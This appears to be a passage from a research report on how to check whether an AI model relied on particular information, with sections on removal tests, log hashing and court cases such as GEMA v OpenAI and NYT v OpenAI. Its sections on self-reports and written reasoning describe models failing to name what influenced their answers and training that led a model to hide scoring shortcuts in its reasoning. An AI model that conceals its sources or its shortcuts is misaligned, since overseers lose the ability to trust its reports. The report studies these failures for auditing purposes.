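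Random sampling causes the same problem here as in retraining, so the tester has to ask the question repeatedly, both with and without the deleted text.

Long agent runs are even harder to test. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, point out that the test assumes one can remove a piece of information without changing the task. That is easy with a user's suggestion but not with a tool result in the middle of an agent's work. Suppose an agent reads a file at step 3, writes itself a note about it, and reports a conclusion at step 400. If the tester deletes only the file, the note still contains the information, and the test will show no dependence on the file. ContextCite has this problem with individual statements in a long response, because it holds the model's earlier text fixed. If the tester instead reruns everything after step 3, the agent may open different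 files and reach a different conclusion by chance. Separating the file's effect from that chance variation would require many full reruns with and without the file. For a search by hundreds of agents, this would be expensive, though probably still much cheaper than training a frontier model once.

Some pieces of information can also affect an answer only in combination. Zhou and colleagues note that testing for this means removing combinations of pieces, and 20 documents have more than a million possible combinations.

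### Asking the model

It would be much cheaper to ask the model what it relied on. Zhou and colleagues checked how far such statements can be trusted. They gave models questions about trivia and common misconceptions, along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end each response by naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or else writing "none". They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion and applied this rule:

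- The suggestion was influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, and at most once in the four reruns.
- It was non-influential if the model did not give the suggested answer, or gave it in at least three of the reruns.
- If the model gave the suggested answer in exactly two reruns, the case did not count.

This rule can go wrong with unlikely answers because it never measures how often the model gives the answer with the suggestion. If a model gives some answer 10% of the time regardless, and happens to give it once when a user suggests it, the rule will label the suggestion influential about 95% of the time. The rule could be badly wrong for a rare scientific finding, but this problem hardly affected these questions. In a check with eight responses with the suggestion and eight without, suggestions labeled influential made the suggested answer more than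 80 percentage points more frequent.

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions to see whether the models named the suggestions that had influenced their answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions a model named and the share of non-influential ones it did not name. Guessing gives 0.50, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine models named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 named more of them, but also named many suggestions that had made no difference.

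The next table shows how confident an observer who starts at 50% would become, given some of these rates. The last row is for an open model that Zhou and colleagues trained to report its sources.

| Model | Influential suggestions named | Non-influential suggestions named | Belief in influence if the model names the suggestion | Belief if it writes "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |
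| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 52% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 87% | 26% |

An admission of influence from Claude Opus 5.5 is thus fairly good evidence that the information affected its answer, but a denial is almost no evidence that it didn't. How often a model acknowledges influence from one source is also a poor guide to how often it acknowledges influence from another. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged 8% of influential user suggestions and 92% of influential answer keys in its system prompt, while GPT-5 acknowledged 16% of the suggestions and none of the eight influential answer keys.

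The training method, CREDIT, uses removal tests to produce correct examples. Zhou and colleagues took a model's own responses, replaced only the closing statement with one that matched the removal test, and fine-tuned the model on the edited responses. On a test set of 105 questions, this raised the balanced accuracy of four open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On the larger set that the frontier models answered, the trained models scored about 0.8.

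A much simpler rule does almost as well as the trained models. Assuming influence whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores between 0.76 and 0.89, since a model rarely arrives at a user's wrong answer unaided. But in most disputes about sources, the answer and the suggestion already match, and the question is why. On those cases the rule is no better than guessing, while the trained models scored between 0.67 and 0.82. CREDIT therefore teaches models to do more than spot a match, but they still make many errors.

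It also barely helped with system prompts. When the system prompt stated an answer, the trained Qwen3-8B almost always followed it, but named the prompt in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer. Users would be least able to discover this kind of influence on their own.

Anyone who can rerun the question has little reason to rely on the model's statement. A single rerun without the suggestion reproduced the labels from four reruns with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is slightly inflated because the single rerun was one of the four. Zhou and colleagues recommend using models' statements alongside such checks, and warn that the same training labels could teach a model to conceal influence. When a closed model answers "none", an outsider can't tell whether it was trained to report influence or to conceal it.

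This concerns information in the context, which the model can process as it answers. A model can't look up a list of its training documents, so there is even less reason to accept its statements about them as evidence.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes mentions sources that the answer omits. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention what had driven their answers, with disclosure rates as low as 25%.

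Reasoning is still more informative than the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that open models acknowledged hints in 87.5% of their reasoning texts and 28.6% of their answers. In Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. These figures come from keyword searches and are rough. When Young scored faithfulness in two other ways, the overall rates were 69.7% and 82.6%. Training does not easily close the gap. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answers. An auditor should therefore ask for the reasoning as well as the answers, but outsiders often can't get it. Zhou and colleagues, for example, could not see the frontier models' reasoning through the companies' interfaces.

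Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's reasoning does not mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. If so, the omission does not prove that the model concealed its use of the hint. A developer would need evidence that the model did not rely on the hint, and the omission does not provide that either. The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models rationalise biased answers to ordinary questions without mentioning the bias, although models that reason at length do so less.

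Training can make a model's written reasoning less candid. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small run that was not part of any released model to estimate what happens when training acts directly on written reasoning. It looked for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without properly doing the task. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

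If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. If training put similar pressure on reasoning that mentioned other people's work, a model might keep using the work but stop mentioning it. In the enzyme search, an agent wrote that it noticed a pattern "by eye". Such a remark is stronger evidence if the developer can show that training never penalised or rewarded the content of the reasoning.

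### Logs of what the model received

A log of inputs records what the model received without relying on the model's account of itself. A complete log contains the model version, the sampling settings, and every input and output. The inputs include system prompts, memory notes, messages from other agents and the full text that each tool returned. For web pages, the log needs the text as well as the address, because pages change.

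If the log is complete and none of the inputs contain the disputed information, the model did not receive it while answering, so it came from training or from the model's own analysis of the inputs. Someone has to read the log to confirm that the information is absent, because a search for exact words would miss a paraphrase.

A log also records the order of events. If an agent describes the repeat array at 10:05 and first opens a paper about it at 10:40, that paper was not the source of the description. A log can also contain actions that a model's report leaves out, such as GPT-6 Astra's search for "SDPO" in Epoch AI's experiment.

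An auditor who has the weights can check the log for missing inputs by giving the model the logged inputs and comparing its output with the logged one. The two may not match exactly even if the log is complete, because chips round differently and one changed token can alter everything after it. But if someone has deleted an important paragraph from a prompt, the model will often assign the logged output a low probability. The check will miss a deleted paragraph that had no effect on the output, which matters to someone who objects to any use of their material.

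Different parties hold different parts of the record:

| Holder | What it can have |
|---|---|
| Company that runs the model | Inputs, outputs and hidden reasoning |
| Operator of the agent software | Tool results, memory notes and messages between agents |
| Outside databases and search services | The queries they received |
| User | The visible conversation |

A developer that runs agents on its own model holds the first two parts. The outside services' records may then be the only records the developer cannot edit, and those records won't exist if the agents searched a downloaded copy of the database. Companies also delete old logs, so they may be gone before a dispute begins. A court can order a company to preserve and disclose what remains.

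To prevent later editing, the operator could commit to the log during the run. The operator's software would hash each entry's text together with a random number and the previous entry's hash, then send the result to an outside timestamping service. The random number stops anyone from identifying a short entry by hashing likely guesses. In a dispute, the operator would reveal the entries and random numbers to an auditor, who would recompute the hashes. Unlike cryptographic proofs of training, hashing text takes little computation, so this would barely slow the agents down.

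The hashes would not show that the log was complete, since the software could omit an input before hashing. To guard against this, an independent company could run the logging software, or the operator could run it on trusted hardware. A dishonest developer could also learn the answer in an unlogged run that had access to the disputed notes, and then log a second run without them. Registering the search in advance would make this harder. The developer would deposit the instructions, the data and the planned number of runs with an outside party, and later account for every run.

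Even then, a developer could have done the first run before registering anything, and a scientist could have heard about the result from a colleague. The log would contain the instruction to look beside a particular enzyme, but not the scientist's reason for choosing that enzyme. An investigator would have to question the scientist and read the project's correspondence to learn the reason.

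## How courts, regulators and auditors use such evidence

Investigators usually need a court or regulator to order a company to release its correspondence, logs or training data. When courts have had such records, they have relied on them far more than on statistical tests. Most rulings so far concern copyright, which protects words and images but not facts or ideas. Judges have therefore asked whether a developer copied a work, and hardly ever whether an output depended on it.

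### Recited lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich court upheld most of GEMA's claims, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The judges were convinced that two of OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in a form that users could retrieve. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the judges treated this memorisation as copying in itself, and CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* adds that reciting the lyrics in answers was a further infringement.

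GEMA's evidence was verbatim extraction, and nobody measured its false positive rate. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept this argument for long, unpredictable passages. The simple prompts also helped GEMA, because they showed that users had not supplied the words. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* lists the prompts among the court's reasons for holding OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs.

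GEMA did not have to show which copy of the lyrics OpenAI had used, because its claim covered the lyrics regardless of where OpenAI had found them. Mestre's dispute is about the source, so the same kind of evidence would help him much less.

The ruling is not final, because OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the first court referred to a Hungarian case in which the EU's Court of Justice was due to clarify the same points of law. The first court also ordered disclosure and left the amount of damages for later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*.

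### An abandoned claim in London

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped this claim after accepting that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. Getty also dropped a claim about particular outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

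In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, a High Court ruling on the final order, the judge required the order to state that Getty had pursued some of its claims as far as closing submissions and then abandoned them. She wanted to prevent anyone from later citing the case as a decision on those claims.

For its training claim, Getty needed to show where the training took place. A model's parameters contain no information about that, so even a perfect membership test would not have been enough. The missing evidence could have come only from records of the training run or testimony from people who had worked on it.

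The remaining copyright question was whether Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November 2025 the court held that it was not, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. A week later the Munich court treated memorised lyrics as copies, but it applied a different law and had seen the model output them. Getty has permission to appeal, and Hogan Lovells still listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

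### Supervised inspection in New York

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought similar cases. In February 2024 the Times asked for documents showing which of its articles were in OpenAI's training data. In September OpenAI told the court it had no efficient way to search the datasets. The court agreed to OpenAI's proposal for a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops.

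In a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times asked for a change to one machine, that the change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive, and that no data was lost. The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

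The most serious allegation is that OpenAI could search for the plaintiffs' articles all along and had already done so. The news organisations say they learned this in April 2026, when the court made an OpenAI witness testify a second time. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the news organisations mischaracterise events in their sanctions motion and object to routine practices. No ruling on the motion appears to have been published.

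Searching the training data avoids the errors of a membership test, but the searchers still depend on the developer to provide all of it. OpenAI had promised to provide the pretraining data that it located "after a reasonable search". It had also deleted some training datasets, so nobody can search those for a particular book any more. In November 2025 a judge ordered its in-house lawyers to hand over their internal messages about the deletions, according to Law360. Those messages may show why OpenAI deleted the datasets.

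Having the files also does not show whether the developer trained on them. In another case, a joint statement by the plaintiffs and Google, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), reports a deadlock over producing certain datasets and confirming their use.

Confidentiality rules also limit who can examine the evidence. In August 2025, a California judge upheld a decision that kept an expert chosen by artists suing Stability AI from seeing highly confidential material (Orrick, 2025, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*). The expert, an academic named Zhao, had released tools intended to disrupt image generators. The judge wrote that Zhao could still testify and that the artists could seek another expert. People who know enough to examine training data well may often have worked for a competitor or against the developer.

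### Twenty million chats

The news organisations also wanted to know how often ChatGPT recites their articles to users. They asked for 120 million chat logs and accepted a sample of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. On 5 January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein rejected this plan and upheld the order to produce the whole sample, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March the court added 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter against recitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

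OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarises both sides' measurements. It is one party's account, and the plaintiffs may describe their own results differently:

| Who tested | What they tested | Verbatim copying found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 million real chats | 24 cases |
| News organisations | Real chats | 0.000002% to 0.00011% of chats |
| OpenAI | Over 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 articles | None |
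| OpenAI | Over 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Three groups of plaintiffs | Over 250 million prompts, some to unreleased models | Parts of under 2.6% of their works |

OpenAI offers these figures as evidence that its models do little harm to the market for news. But at a rate of 24 cases in 20 million chats, ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 cases, and *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs.

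The figures are poor evidence about what was in the training data. Few users ask for old news articles, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests. The Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues showed that a model fails to continue most of the passages it trained on, even when nothing blocks the output. OpenAI's memorandum acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected contained news articles, and OpenAI does not use the low rates to deny training on news.

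The plaintiffs object that the sample is biased. They say OpenAI replaced over a million of the chosen logs because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. If recitation was ten times as common in the missing logs as in the rest, the original sample would have contained about 43 cases instead of 24, still a very low rate. A bigger uncertainty comes from the billions of chats that the plaintiffs say OpenAI deleted before sampling, particularly if people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall tended to delete their chats.

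The logs also mix answers based on articles ChatGPT learned in training with answers based on articles it fetched from the web during the chat. The lawsuit covers both, and the distinction could decide part of the case. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposed brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation thinks the training is probably lawful under fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission, but that reproducing fetched pages probably is not. Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the recited passage, such as a log of what the software fetched.

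Another dispute concerns the examples of copied articles that the Times attached to its original complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked for the prompts used to produce them and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on them. The prompts matter because they may contain part of the copied article and would show how easily an ordinary user could obtain such a copy.

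OpenAI has asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that its use was fair. The court had not ruled by 2 November 2026, when Rijo put the number of works at issue at 10.8 million.

### Who has to prove what

In a US civil case, the person who alleges copying normally has to show that it is more likely than not. A test result with a likelihood ratio of $LR$ achieves this only if the probability before the test was above

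$$\frac{1}{1+LR}$$

In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a positive result for a document seen once had a ratio of 3.8 with an ideal reference model and at most 1.6 without one. The probability of use based on the other evidence would therefore have to exceed 21% in the first case and 38% in the second. For a document seen eight times, the ratio was 79, so a probability above about 1% would be enough. The weak tests thus help only an accuser who already has a fairly good case, usually built by showing that the developer obtained a collection containing the work.

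Accusers most need statistical tests before disclosure begins, when they can see only a model's outputs. Under US rules, a complaint must make plausible allegations but does not have to prove them. A judge dismissed one group of authors' direct infringement claim in August 2025, and Morgante (2025), in *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma*, asks how anyone can prove use when the datasets are secret. In a later complaint, authors suing NVIDIA alleged that it had taken their books from "shadow libraries" (online collections of pirated books). Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that this was enough for their direct infringement claim to proceed. In April 2026 another judge let direct infringement claims against the AI companies MosaicML and Databricks proceed, according to *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026).

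Disclosure reduces the need for such tests because it gives the accuser better evidence. In the authors' case against Anthropic, the U.S. District Court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) describes how the company downloaded at least two million pirated books in July 2022, and quotes employees' messages about the source. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use. The remaining claim was that Anthropic had downloaded and kept pirated copies, so the authors had to match titles to files, not prove that any book had affected Claude. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

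After a developer discloses its training data, a test with a known false positive rate is still useful for checking whether the disclosure is complete. If a newspaper's hidden canary has the lowest loss of 1,000 candidates but does not appear in the disclosed data, some of the data is probably missing.

Courts can also hold missing records against the party that lost them. The news organisations want the judge to find that complete logs would have shown substantial recitation, and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of chats. Under US rules, courts can impose the most severe penalties for losing electronic records only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. A developer that expects a dispute therefore has a strong reason to keep its logs, even if it believes they would clear it.

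### The test for expert evidence

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering the expert to show that the method is probably reliable and that the expert applied it reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
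- whether other experts have reviewed and published it
- its known or potential error rate, and any standards for carrying it out
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

Judges already apply this test in AI copyright cases. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2024) used it to decide which expert opinions a jury could hear in a suit by the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a legal research company. But no reported ruling appears to have admitted or excluded a membership inference test or a training data attribution score.

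The closest dispute is in the authors' case against MosaicML and Databricks. In July 2026 the companies asked the judge to exclude an expert who had used ChatGPT to assess whether a model had memorised the authors' works. They argued that prompting a chatbot and repeating its answers is not expertise (Mealey's, *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert*, 2026). In August, authors in what appears to be the same case replied that using a language model for testing was no reason to exclude him (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026). The companies' objection would be weaker if the expert had measured the chatbot's errors, for example by having it judge outputs from models known not to have trained on the books. A hearing on whether the case needs a trial was due on 18 December 2026 (PayAuthors, *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML*, 2026).

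The methods differ most on the error rate:

| Method | Is the rate of false positives known? | Main objection in court |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn canary | Yes, by design | The owner must have planted it before releasing the data |
| Long verbatim passage | No, but coincidence is implausible | It does not show which copy the model learned from |
| Membership test on one text | Not for a commercial model | Near-copies can cause false alarms |
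| Dataset inference | Only if the owner withheld texts at random | Drafts and later texts are a poor comparison |
| Influence score | No | It often disagrees with retraining |
| PRISM | Roughly, from eight used datasets and one model | Nobody appears to have replicated it |
| Removal test on a prompt | Yes, from repeated runs | It needs the full log and the same model |

Membership inference would do well on two of the *Daubert* factors, since researchers have tested it extensively and published the results. It would do badly on the error rate, and its general acceptance is doubtful, since papers by Zhang, Das et al. and by Ertan et al. argue against relying on such tests as evidence.

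These factors are guidelines, so a judge could admit a weak test and let the other side challenge it in front of the jury. A developer's expert has to meet the same standard, so one who testifies that a test found no trace of a book should have to give the test's detection rate and false alarm rate.

Who funded a study can also matter. OpenAI says the plaintiffs cited a study without disclosing that their lawyers had funded it. According to OpenAI, the court granted the company's motion over the study in October 2026, and the plaintiffs then withdrew it.

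### Anonymity under European data protection law

EU data protection law places the burden of proof on the company, which must demonstrate that it complies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how this applies to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. If a model contains no personal data, it is anonymous and the law does not apply to the model itself. The Board accepts a developer's claim of anonymity only if the chance of anyone extracting personal data used in training from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

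The Board tells regulators to examine how the developer chose and prepared the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resists attacks, including membership inference and the extraction or reconstruction of training data. If the developer's documents do not show that its protections work, a regulator can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

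A failed membership test is more useful for arguing that a model is anonymous than for settling whether a record was used in training. If the best available attack can hardly detect whether a record was in the training data, that supports the claim that outsiders cannot learn this from the model. Suppose Anthropic showed that nobody could detect Mestre's chats in Claude. This would help it argue that the model is anonymous, but Mestre still would not know whether the company had trained on them.

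An average result could still mislead a regulator, because repeated text is much easier to detect. A developer who tested only records that appeared once could miss the people whose details appear on many websites. A better attack could also overturn the finding later, even if the model hasn't changed.

EU law also lets people ask a company directly what personal data it holds about them and what it uses the data for. The answer is still the company's own statement, but a regulator can demand the records it is based on.

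### Orders to delete models

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed using biometric information from users' photos. This went further than asking a company to remove the data's influence from a model. Everalbum had 90 days to delete them and send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming the deletion.

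Later orders took the same approach. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the Commission required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images from its facial recognition system and anything developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

Deleting a model avoids most of the difficulties of verifying unlearning, since no weights remain that could hold the information. It may still be unclear whether other copies exist or whether the company built a later model from the deleted one. On these points, a sworn statement is less reliable evidence than an inspection but better than a press release, because lying under oath is a crime. The Commission can also demand records and further reports from companies under its orders, and none of this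 evidence relies on a statistical test of a model.

These were small, specialised systems. Deleting a frontier language model because of one person's chats would be far more drastic, so a regulator might accept retraining or approximate unlearning instead. The regulator would then need checks that deletion makes unnecessary. Opinion 28/2024 gives European regulators a similar range of options, from erasing part of a dataset to erasing the model.

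### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10%. They also state whether they trained on users' interactions with their models and on text generated by other models.

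The template does not require a list of individual works. An author whose small website is missing from the list of domains cannot conclude that the developer didn't train on it. The question about user interactions is more useful in a case like Mestre's, because the developer must answer it publicly for a named model. But a "yes" would not reveal whose chats the developer had used.

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate amount of data, whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information, and the dates the developers first used the datasets.

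Neither law requires anyone to check these statements against the training data. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave the European Commission power to enforce the duty from August 2026, including through fines, but its preamble says that the Commission's AI Office should not assess the training data work by work. AB 2013 does not provide for audits or name an agency to enforce it. A summary under either law is therefore the developer's own account, although a false one could expose the developer to penalties or become evidence in a lawsuit.

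### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

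These arrangements mainly cover whether models behave safely and whether the companies manage the risks well. It is unclear whether either company lets the evaluators search its training data. If Anthropic did, METR's staff could check whether the software that excludes user chats had run for a given version of Claude. To look for the Copenhagen team's material, they would also need the text of the chats from Mestre and a mandate to investigate a single complaint.
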